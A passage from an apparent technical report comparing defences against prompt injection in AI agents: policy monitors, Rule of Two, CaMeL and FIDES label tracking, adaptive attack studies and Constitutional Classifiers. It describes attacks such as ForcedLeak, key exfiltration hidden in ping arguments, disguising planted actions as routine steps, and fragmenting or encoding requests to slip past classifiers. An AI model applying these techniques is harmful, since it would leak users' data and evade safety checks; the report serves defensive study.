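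The test was limited to eight user tasks in each of three areas, and in one of them, office work, no attack succeeded even without a defence. In the other two, banking and Slack, the average attack success rate fell from about 39% to 6% with the defence, and to 4% under the adaptive attack. There was only one adaptive attack, written by hand, and the researchers suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. With the defence, the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

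*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. A language model repeatedly revised the planted text, using only the success rates of earlier versions. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the standard attack's success rate close to zero, but the revised attacks got through all of them except Progent. PIGuard, an input classifier, had blocked every standard attack but let 28.0% of the revised ones succeed. The attacker had few attempts and no information about which defence it faced, so a better-informed attacker might do better. Still, the result fits the claim that a fixed rule is harder to get around than a classifier.

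### Someone has to write the rules

The monitor can only enforce the policy it has, and a good policy is hard to write when the task is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much each left open. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. People often delegate this way, but nobody can list the permitted actions for such a request in advance.

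Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. In most of the others, a system can plan the steps at the start. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, the agent needs to read a file and send money. The researchers built 60 harder tasks that require replanning, with an average of 33 tools available, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Progent's usefulness fell sharply on these tasks because it is hard to write accurate rules for so many tools. Two input filters, PIGuard and another classifier, did worse. They could not tell the helpful instructions from the hostile ones, and the agents completed almost no tasks.

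*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats writing policies as an open research problem. A user may say "don't share anything sensitive", but a monitor needs a precise test for what counts as sensitive. A language model can propose one, but nobody can yet prove that it matches what the user meant. If it doesn't, the monitor will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

Rules also go out of date. O'Reilly's essay describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's customer-service agents that researchers disclosed in 2025. The researchers planted instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to a web address on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. Salesforce's registration of that address had lapsed, and the researchers had bought the address for about five dollars.

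### Permitted tools, harmful details

Even when a list of permitted tools is up to date, an attacker can exploit the arguments passed to those tools. Claude Code once asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it gave to ping. The computer then looked up the address by sending it, including the keys, to a server that the attacker controlled.

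A tighter rule could have limited ping to known addresses. But some tools are useful only if their arguments can vary, which leaves the monitor with less to check them against. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a new supplier's invoice requests, there is no earlier record to compare the payment details with. A record showing that the account number came from an unverified document would help. Progent examines the names and arguments of tool calls, but as Narisetty and colleagues point out, it does not track where the arguments came from.

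## The case for controlling the path from reading to writing

The third view holds that the source of a tool call's contents matters most. Its supporters argue that neither reading nor writing is very dangerous alone. An assistant that reads spam can do little harm if it cannot act, and a spammer cannot influence an assistant that reads only its user's words. They see the serious risk in letting untrusted text influence a powerful action, so they want rules for that combination.

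### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known version of this argument in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use it to steal data. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to reach the agent, or no way to get the data out.

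A developer can apply this test without predicting an attacker's wording or measuring how well a model resists it. The test matters even more to people who assemble their own agents. Willison lists more than a dozen products where researchers had found this weakness, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. But a user who connects one company's email tool to another company's file tool can recreate the combination, and neither company can prevent it. A single tool can also be enough, as with a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes.

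### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, also covers agents that change things. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrusted input.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (edit a record or make a payment, for example) or communicate externally.

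Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session. The email assistant described earlier has all three, and each of Meta's remedies for the spam attack removes one of them.

| Pairing kept | Change to the email assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
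| A and C | It has no access to the inbox or other private data | Replies that draw on earlier mail |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. An agent can also switch which two it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first does research on the internet without access to private data, then gives up its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text stays in the context, but it can no longer make the agent send anything out.

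Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covered more than data theft. He soon added an objection to the post. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change state (C) as safe, but the two can do harm without any private data. A hostile web page could make an agent post abuse or fill in thousands of forms. An exception for this combination would fix the problem, but the rule could then no longer simply allow any two properties.

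Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege. Meta intends the rule to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection, and it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

The rule is also imprecise, because it depends on what an agent could do during a session, even if the untrusted text never reaches the private data or the risky action. Engineers have tried to get the same protection with fewer restrictions by tracking when these actually mix.

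### Two models with different powers

One way to keep untrusted text away from the tools is to use two models. Willison proposed this approach, the dual-LLM pattern, in April 2023 (recounted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

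Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise three new emails and send the summary to a manager.

1. The privileged model requests the emails. Ordinary software fetches them, stores them under a name such as EMAILS, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of EMAILS. The quarantined model reads the text and writes one, which the software stores as SUMMARY.
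3. The privileged model writes a call to send SUMMARY to the manager. The software inserts the real text just before sending it.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The email can still spoil the summary, because the quarantined model might follow an instruction to leave it blank, but the email cannot add a recipient or start a new task.

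This design does not stop the doctored invoice from earlier in the report, because the attacker changes only the data that passes through the plan. The privileged model would correctly plan to find the account number and pay the bill, but the quarantined model would then copy out the thief's account number.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds a check on that data. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads anything untrusted (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The program, written in a restricted form of Python, sets out which tools to call and where each result goes. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs it.

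For each value it stores, the interpreter also records the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and this information, then allows or denies the call. A policy for payments could require the account number to come from the company's own records. The number on the doctored invoice has a different source, so the policy would deny the payment even though the number looks normal.

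In tests its designers reported in 2025, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Planning first offers little protection if the user tells the agent to do whatever a document asks. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a test in which CaMeL, with its policies switched off, was asked to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any of several tools, depending on what the file requested. An attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, even though the privileged model had never read the file.

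### A worked example with labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels everything an agent reads. One label records trust and the other records who may read the item. When the model reads several items together, anything it writes next could depend on any of them. The context therefore takes the lowest trust level among them, and only people who may read every item may read the result:

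T_context = the lowest of T₁, …, Tₙ

R_context = R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Here Tᵢ is the trust level of item i and Rᵢ is the set of people who may read it. Under the strictest policy, the agent may send a message to a group of people G only if

T_context = trusted, and G ⊆ R_context

The trust rule works like Biba's scheme in which a program sinks to the level of the least trusted thing it has read.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to fetch the minutes of Friday's meeting, summarise the new mail, and then send the minutes to a colleague, Priya. The new mail includes a message from a stranger.

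| Item the assistant reads | Label on the item | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The minutes | Trusted, user and Priya may read | Trusted, user and Priya may read |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, user and Priya may read |

In the email, the stranger tells the assistant to send them the minutes. If the model obeys, its call fails both tests, because the context is untrusted and the stranger isn't allowed to read the minutes. The call fails even if no part of the system recognises the email as an attack.

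The assistant then tries to send the minutes to Priya, as the user asked. Priya may read them, so the call passes the secrecy test. But the policy blocks this legitimate task because the call fails the trust test. The labels do not show whether it came from the user's request or from the stranger's email.

Dropping the trust test would let this message through. The stranger still could not receive the minutes, but could use their email to persuade the assistant to send Priya false minutes.

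### Getting the blocked task through

The simplest remedy is to start a new session. If the user then asks the assistant only to send the minutes to Priya, the context contains nothing from the stranger and the call passes. This works only if no untrusted text carries over. If the assistant had saved a note about the stranger's email and read it in the new session, the note would need to keep its untrusted label.

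In FIDES, Costa and colleagues avoid most restarts by hiding only text that would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model can read everything else. The stranger's email goes into a named variable, and a quarantined model summarises it for the user. The planning model's context stays trusted, so it can send the minutes to Priya in the same session. CaMeL and FIDES both keep their planners away from untrusted data, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this allows more flexible rules.

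Hiding the email from the planner is not enough if the next step depends on what the email contains. For example, a user might ask the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if anyone has requested one. The planner then needs input on whether anyone has, and that input comes from untrusted mail.

Endorsement means deliberately treating such a value as trusted enough for a particular use. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy can let the planner act on that answer. A hostile email could still cause a false "yes", but a one-word answer can't contain an instruction to forward the inbox. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time into another variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

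A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among three tasks carries about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3). The limit weakens if the agent can keep asking, because twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, enough to encode a short message. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because few of the tasks needed it, so its effect on security is largely untested.

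### How much work the labels block

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, in which 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text as FIDES does, without enforcing any policy, cut this to 21. When the policies were enforced, no attacks succeeded, even against the ordinary agent.

As soon as the ordinary agent read something untrusted, it lost the use of many tools for the rest of the task. Its completion rate fell from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks. With the same policies, FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES improved from 41% to 68% on those tasks.

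Other systems have similar problems. The table shows completion rates on AgentDojo tasks when nobody is attacking. The tests used different models and tasks, so the rates can be compared fairly only within each row.

| System | Tasks | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, tested by Costa and colleagues | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
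| CaMeL, in reruns by Garby and colleagues | Banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| SPA, from Girrens and Wang | All four areas | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| The typed-program system of Zhou and colleagues | Slack | 71% | 38% |

SPA shows why the losses are so large. It writes a complete plan for each request and follows the labels through every step before any tool runs. If one step would break a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. A summary of a stranger's email is as untrusted as the email itself, and so is anything based on that summary. In the single-request tests, SPA rejected about 53% of plans, typically because an untrusted result would have become an argument to a more sensitive tool.

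SPA also keeps labels between requests. If it saves an invoice on Monday, the planner receives only a description of it on Tuesday. When the plan retrieves the account number, the untrusted label comes back with it, and a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject the number. This blocks the doctored invoice, but also a legitimate one from the same source.

On AgentDojo, the label checks added little measurable protection in return. Without them, attacks on SPA succeeded in only four of 949 test cases (0.4%), because its planner never receives the results of its tools. The checks reduced this to zero. In a version of the benchmark where tasks run over several requests, they lowered the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

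Garby and colleagues found something similar when they sorted AgentDojo's banking attacks. In 97 of 144 cases, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat the attack. Only the other 47 cases required labels, because there the attacker could still exploit the right plan.

These results probably understate the value of labels. Most of AgentDojo's attacks are attempts to give the agent a new task, whereas the doctored invoice changes the details of a task the user wants done. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack barely tests whether planted text can do damage in a later request. A benchmark with a larger share of attacks that falsify details, such as account numbers, might show a much larger benefit.

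### Finer rules and better tracking

Some newer designs block fewer actions by labelling parts of an action separately. FIDES allows this to some extent, since a policy can require a trusted recipient but accept a message that contains untrusted text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this to every sensitive field in a tool call. The agent may take the path of a file that needs repair from an error log that an attacker could have edited, once trusted code has checked that the path is valid, but it may not use the log to choose the tool or mark the repair as approved. In 400 coding trials, the agent completed 231 tasks safely and no unauthorised action got through.

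Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could fail to mark data as secret when a program skipped a step. Suppose a variable called "rich" starts out as true and public, and the program sets it to false only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as secret. The program can then send an email whenever "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarted failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracked labels, so a hostile program could leak a secret one bit at a time by failing repeatedly.

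Python makes such holes hard to rule out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs difficult to analyse before they run, such as error handling that changes the order of steps.

Garby, Gordon and Sands therefore designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They used the proof checker Lean to prove noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted parts of the results have the same probabilities, though the untrusted inputs may still affect whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

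They also built an agent, Randori, in this language. It first tests its program in an artificial world and corrects any errors there, so untrusted data from the real world cannot influence the corrections. The model may endorse particular values in the program, but it must choose them before it reads any outside data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of runs with its label checks on, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

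This is a real improvement, although the test had only 16 user tasks, each repeated three times. Much of the gain depends on endorsement. With endorsement disabled on two of the models, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% on one and from about 65% to 54% on the other. Endorsement also removes part of the proof's protection, because the system treats an endorsed value as trusted even if it isn't trustworthy.

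Coding agents are harder to label because one typed command can open many files and contact several websites. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitored version of the shell, the program that runs such commands. Flowsh tracks which files and sites a command uses and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the policy check, but it checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall data from an outside server.

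Flowsh's network rule is looser than the one in the worked example. It allows a request if either the context is trusted or the recipient is permitted to read the data. The assistant could therefore send the minutes to Priya even after reading the stranger's email, but it could not send them to the stranger.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol and compared it with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe. The approver never made a mistake.

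| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office and research tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Command-line tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 |

The researchers also ran attacks with no approver. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's output once the model has read the planted text. All 51 attacks succeeded with the permissive sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded with Flowsh. This is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed list of injections, because the result with Flowsh doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

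The office and research results also support the trifecta's central claim. Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of tasks that did not need both untrusted and confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that needed both. With an approver, it completed 21 of those 27. Almost all the failures therefore came from tasks that needed the combination Willison had warned about, but those made up more than half of the tasks.

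Labels can also protect secrets from someone who talks the agent into revealing them without using an injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. Against one kind of disguised request, it cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. A label cannot show whether a reworded message still reveals a private record, so FlowSeal uses a separate model to check, and that model does not see the attacker's conversation.

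### Wrong labels

All these guarantees depend on data being labeled correctly when it enters the system. In the main FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This is a reasonable way to test FIDES, but a company cannot know in advance which of its data an attacker will use.

Flowsh gives everything from a website the same label. This is awkward for GitHub, where a user's own code sits alongside comments from strangers. A stranger's comment can influence protected files if the user labels the site trusted, but labelling it untrusted makes the user's own code untrusted too. Kim and colleagues labelled the main sources of software packages as trusted in their tests. If an attacker published a malicious package there, Flowsh would label it trusted too.

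Policies can be wrong in the same way. Girrens and Wang warn that a mistake in the rules for a tool can let unsafe plans through or block safe ones. Someone has to decide how much trust each tool requires, which is similar to writing permissions for Progent.

### Attacks that labels allow

Labels offer little protection when the harm is in the answer itself. If a stranger sends an email with instructions that make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, the summary will be labeled untrusted, but the user asked for a summary of untrusted mail and expects to see it. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless by default. SPA can black out untrusted text before displaying it, but that would hide the whole summary. The product summary that omits customer complaints would reach the user for the same reason.

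Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file's contents to do the task, and the attack failed when the researchers disabled endorsement. But without endorsement, the agent could not have paid a genuine bill from that file either.

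## Which is easier to recognise, a hostile input or a harmful output?

Labels can stop an attack that nobody has recognised, but they also stop a lot of legitimate work. Developers who want to block less need a check that can tell bad items from good ones. Where they should put it depends partly on whether hostile text is easier to recognise than a harmful answer or action.

Any such check lets some bad items through and stops some good ones. Making it stricter usually leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, so a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. How well the check performs also depends on whether the attacker adapts to it.

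### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen to suit each one. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised most of the rates above 90%.

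In every attack, the attacker repeatedly wrote some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, and used the score to write something better. The researchers automated this in several ways. In one, a language model kept rewriting the most promising texts. In another, an attacking model learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

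One of the 12 defences, spotlighting, marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to concentrate on it. The fixed attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it in about 1% of test cases, while the adaptive search succeeded in over 95%. The table gives the results for the main defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded |
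|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |

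The classifiers are the most direct test of whether a program can recognise hostile text, because that is all they do. The automated attacker had an advantage, since it saw each classifier's confidence score after every try, which an outsider normally would not. But the human contestants, with only limited feedback, still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the classifiers.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if at least one contestant succeeded.

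These rates do not predict how often an ordinary spammer would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. They also warn against using the rates to rank the defences, because they tested them on different tasks. They still think classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

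### Why hostile text looks ordinary

Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task, with no visible attempt to override the user. In one case, an assistant rescheduling a meeting read that company policy required it to delete a certain file as part of the change.

A real company could have such a policy, and as with the restructuring email described earlier, a classifier cannot determine from the text alone whether the policy exists. A stricter classifier would flag the sentence, but it would also flag genuine notes about company procedure. Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers already raised more false alarms on harmless data than the other defences.

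The model that carries out the task is better placed than a separate classifier to judge whether deleting a file has anything to do with moving a meeting. The training methods described earlier aim to improve this judgement, and the results have improved a great deal since 2025.

### A better attacker

By autumn 2026, attacks written by people rarely succeeded against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time when reused on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Reused attacks are easier to resist than new ones written for the model being tested. Still, the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, thought human red-teaming might be running out of things to find and wanted to know whether a stronger attacker could find more.

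In one of 100 constructed scenarios, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the booking tool's reply and tries to make the assistant record specific blood-pressure and heart-rate figures in a health app. The attack succeeds only if the assistant calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could try 20 texts on the defending model, for a total of 320 tries per scenario. The agents left notes for their teammates on a shared board, read summaries of the other teams' notes, and could look up the best attempts so far. Each team started with a description of a strategy that had worked on an older Gemini model.

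With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the group succeeded in the following shares of scenarios.

| Defending model | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The choice of attacking model made a large difference. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon and found no successful attack in 150 tries. A developer who tested only with those attackers would have reported perfect resistance.

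Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon was the better attacker because its agents noticed promising approaches sooner and concentrated on them. The agents were also better at rewording the text to arouse less suspicion and at making the planted action look like something the user's task needed. This last technique got past the classifiers in 2025. If more capable attackers get better at it, hostile inputs will look more like normal ones.

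The 34% probably overstates the danger from harmful attacks. The researchers deliberately used harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions, not whether it recognises that theft is wrong. A model might record a heart rate for a stranger but refuse to send a stranger the user's passwords. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a weaker attacking model with 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

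On the other hand, 320 tries is not many for a determined attacker. The success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% to 34% when the number of tries roughly doubled, with no sign in the results that it had stopped rising.

### One attempt and a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

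In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with one, ten and a hundred attack attempts. According to the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published at release, the attacks came from a contest for expert red-teamers, and Gray Swan picked ones that had worked on several models. The table compares the formula with the success rates reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

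| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate is close to the formula at ten attempts and far below it at a hundred. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of them are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt, and that the rest never fail. The average success rate is then

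0.63 × (1 − 0.925ᵏ)

This gives 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too. The results also don't show that more than a third of the scenarios are safe, because Gray Swan drew on a collection of existing attacks, and new ones written for the scenarios that resisted those might succeed.

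The right figure depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends one message to each of 1,000 similar assistants could expect about 47 successes at the single-attempt rate of 4.7%. Someone who keeps attacking one assistant, without knowing which kind of scenario they are facing, has a 63% chance of getting in within a hundred attempts.

The same gap appears in Anthropic's tests, which used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks. In coding tasks with Opus 4.5's extended reasoning switched on, Shade succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts and in 10% of cases within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded in about 45% of cases within 200 attempts.

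Progress since then has been large but uneven. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that last figure only to 57.1%. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4.5 had resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test, so the newer model apparently did worse, although the attacks may have improved in between. The tests also seem to have been small, because all the 200-attempt rates for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth. That suggests 14 scenarios, so a single scenario would change the rate by about seven points.

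The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card for Anthropic's newer models, notes a further improvement against indirect prompt injection.

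Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for scenarios and attacks of that kind. The test also used only one attacker, and Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score too until Kurakin and colleagues attacked it with a stronger model.

### A filter for known secrets

Some outputs are much easier to judge than any of these inputs. If a company wants to keep a particular password from leaving its system, a program can search every answer for that password.

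Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They put three secrets, including a login token and a database ID, into the standing instructions of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro played a hostile user. In each round, it sent ten messages, then rewrote the ones that came closest to extracting the secrets and added some new approaches. Each campaign ended after 500 rounds, or earlier if an answer scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for severity, the score for revealing all three secrets.

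| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Input filter (a list of suspicious patterns plus a language model) | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Telling the model which instructions have priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Did not fail |
| All of these together | Did not fail |

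The output filter blocks any answer that contains a piece of the assistant's standing instructions. Deep and colleagues attribute its success to two advantages of output-side rules described earlier: the filter had to look for only three secrets, however many ways there were to ask for them, and it is ordinary code, so arguments don't affect it.

This reasoning is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the table suggests. The scoring program counted a leak only if the answer contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter looked for exact matches in the same text. It removed almost exactly the answers that the scoring program would have counted, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed however many attacks there were.

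An answer that encoded the password, or spelled it out one character at a time, would have passed the filter and also scored zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and they even saw attackers infer information about a secret from changes in the assistant's refusals, which leaves no matching text. So the test shows that the filter stops exact copies, but it doesn't rule out other leaks.

The reported totals also don't add up. The researchers describe three runs of the output filter and three of the combined defence, with 5,000 attacks per run. That makes 30,000 attacks, but they report 15,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI testing, and the paper recommends the company's services. The result could still be correct, but both points are reasons for someone else to repeat the experiment.

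Another test in the same paper weakens the claim that only output filtering works. When the researchers removed the output filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None scored above 0.10, whereas leaking one complete secret would have scored 0.30. The remaining defences had each failed when used alone, but together they prevented any secret from leaking in full.

The paper also does not measure how many harmless answers the filter blocks. These false alarms could be a problem in practice, because an assistant may have good reason to repeat part of its instructions, such as its name or the shop's opening hours. A filter that looked only for the passwords would avoid most of them.

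Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords out of the model's instructions and letting other software use them on the model's behalf. This limits what the model reads, and a model that has never read a password cannot copy, reword or encode it in its output.

### Reading the answer beside the question

Most harmful answers do not contain a known string that a filter could match. Instructions for making a weapon can take as many forms as a request for them, so a program that detects such instructions has to classify text by its meaning.

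Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are language models trained on artificial examples, which Anthropic generates from written rules about what is allowed. The rules allow chemistry homework, for instance, but not help with making a banned chemical weapon. In the first version, one classifier read the user's messages and another read the model's answers. Anthropic reports that the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38%.

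In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to get past separate input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments, scatters them through a long text and has the model put them together, so the input classifier has nothing obvious to find. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in substitute words, such as the name of a food flavouring in place of a dangerous chemical's. The answer looks innocent to an output classifier that is not given the message explaining the code.

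The disguise can make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two attacks of this kind to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A check on the output can therefore be useful even when attackers evade it, because they may get a worse answer. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a cleverer disguise might reduce accuracy less.

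To deal with both problems, the researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the user's message. They paid people to attack both systems and counted an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000.

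The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced

13 × 226,000 / 695,000 ≈ 4.2 failures

If failures occur at random at that rate, the chance of two or fewer is

e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

So a system no better than the old one would do this well about one time in five. The exchange classifier also took more work to break completely. Four of the attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

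Some of the improvement may also come from the exchange classifier's larger model, and not from reading the two sides together. The old system used a small model to read answers, which is why the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute to run. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little.

Later versions provide more evidence and use much less compute. In the first of them, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. In the version Anthropic built for everyday use, a probe screens exchanges first, using a simple calculation on internal activity that the guarded model produces anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the two then decide together.

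| System | Serious failures | Running cost compared with separate classifiers | Share of real traffic refused |
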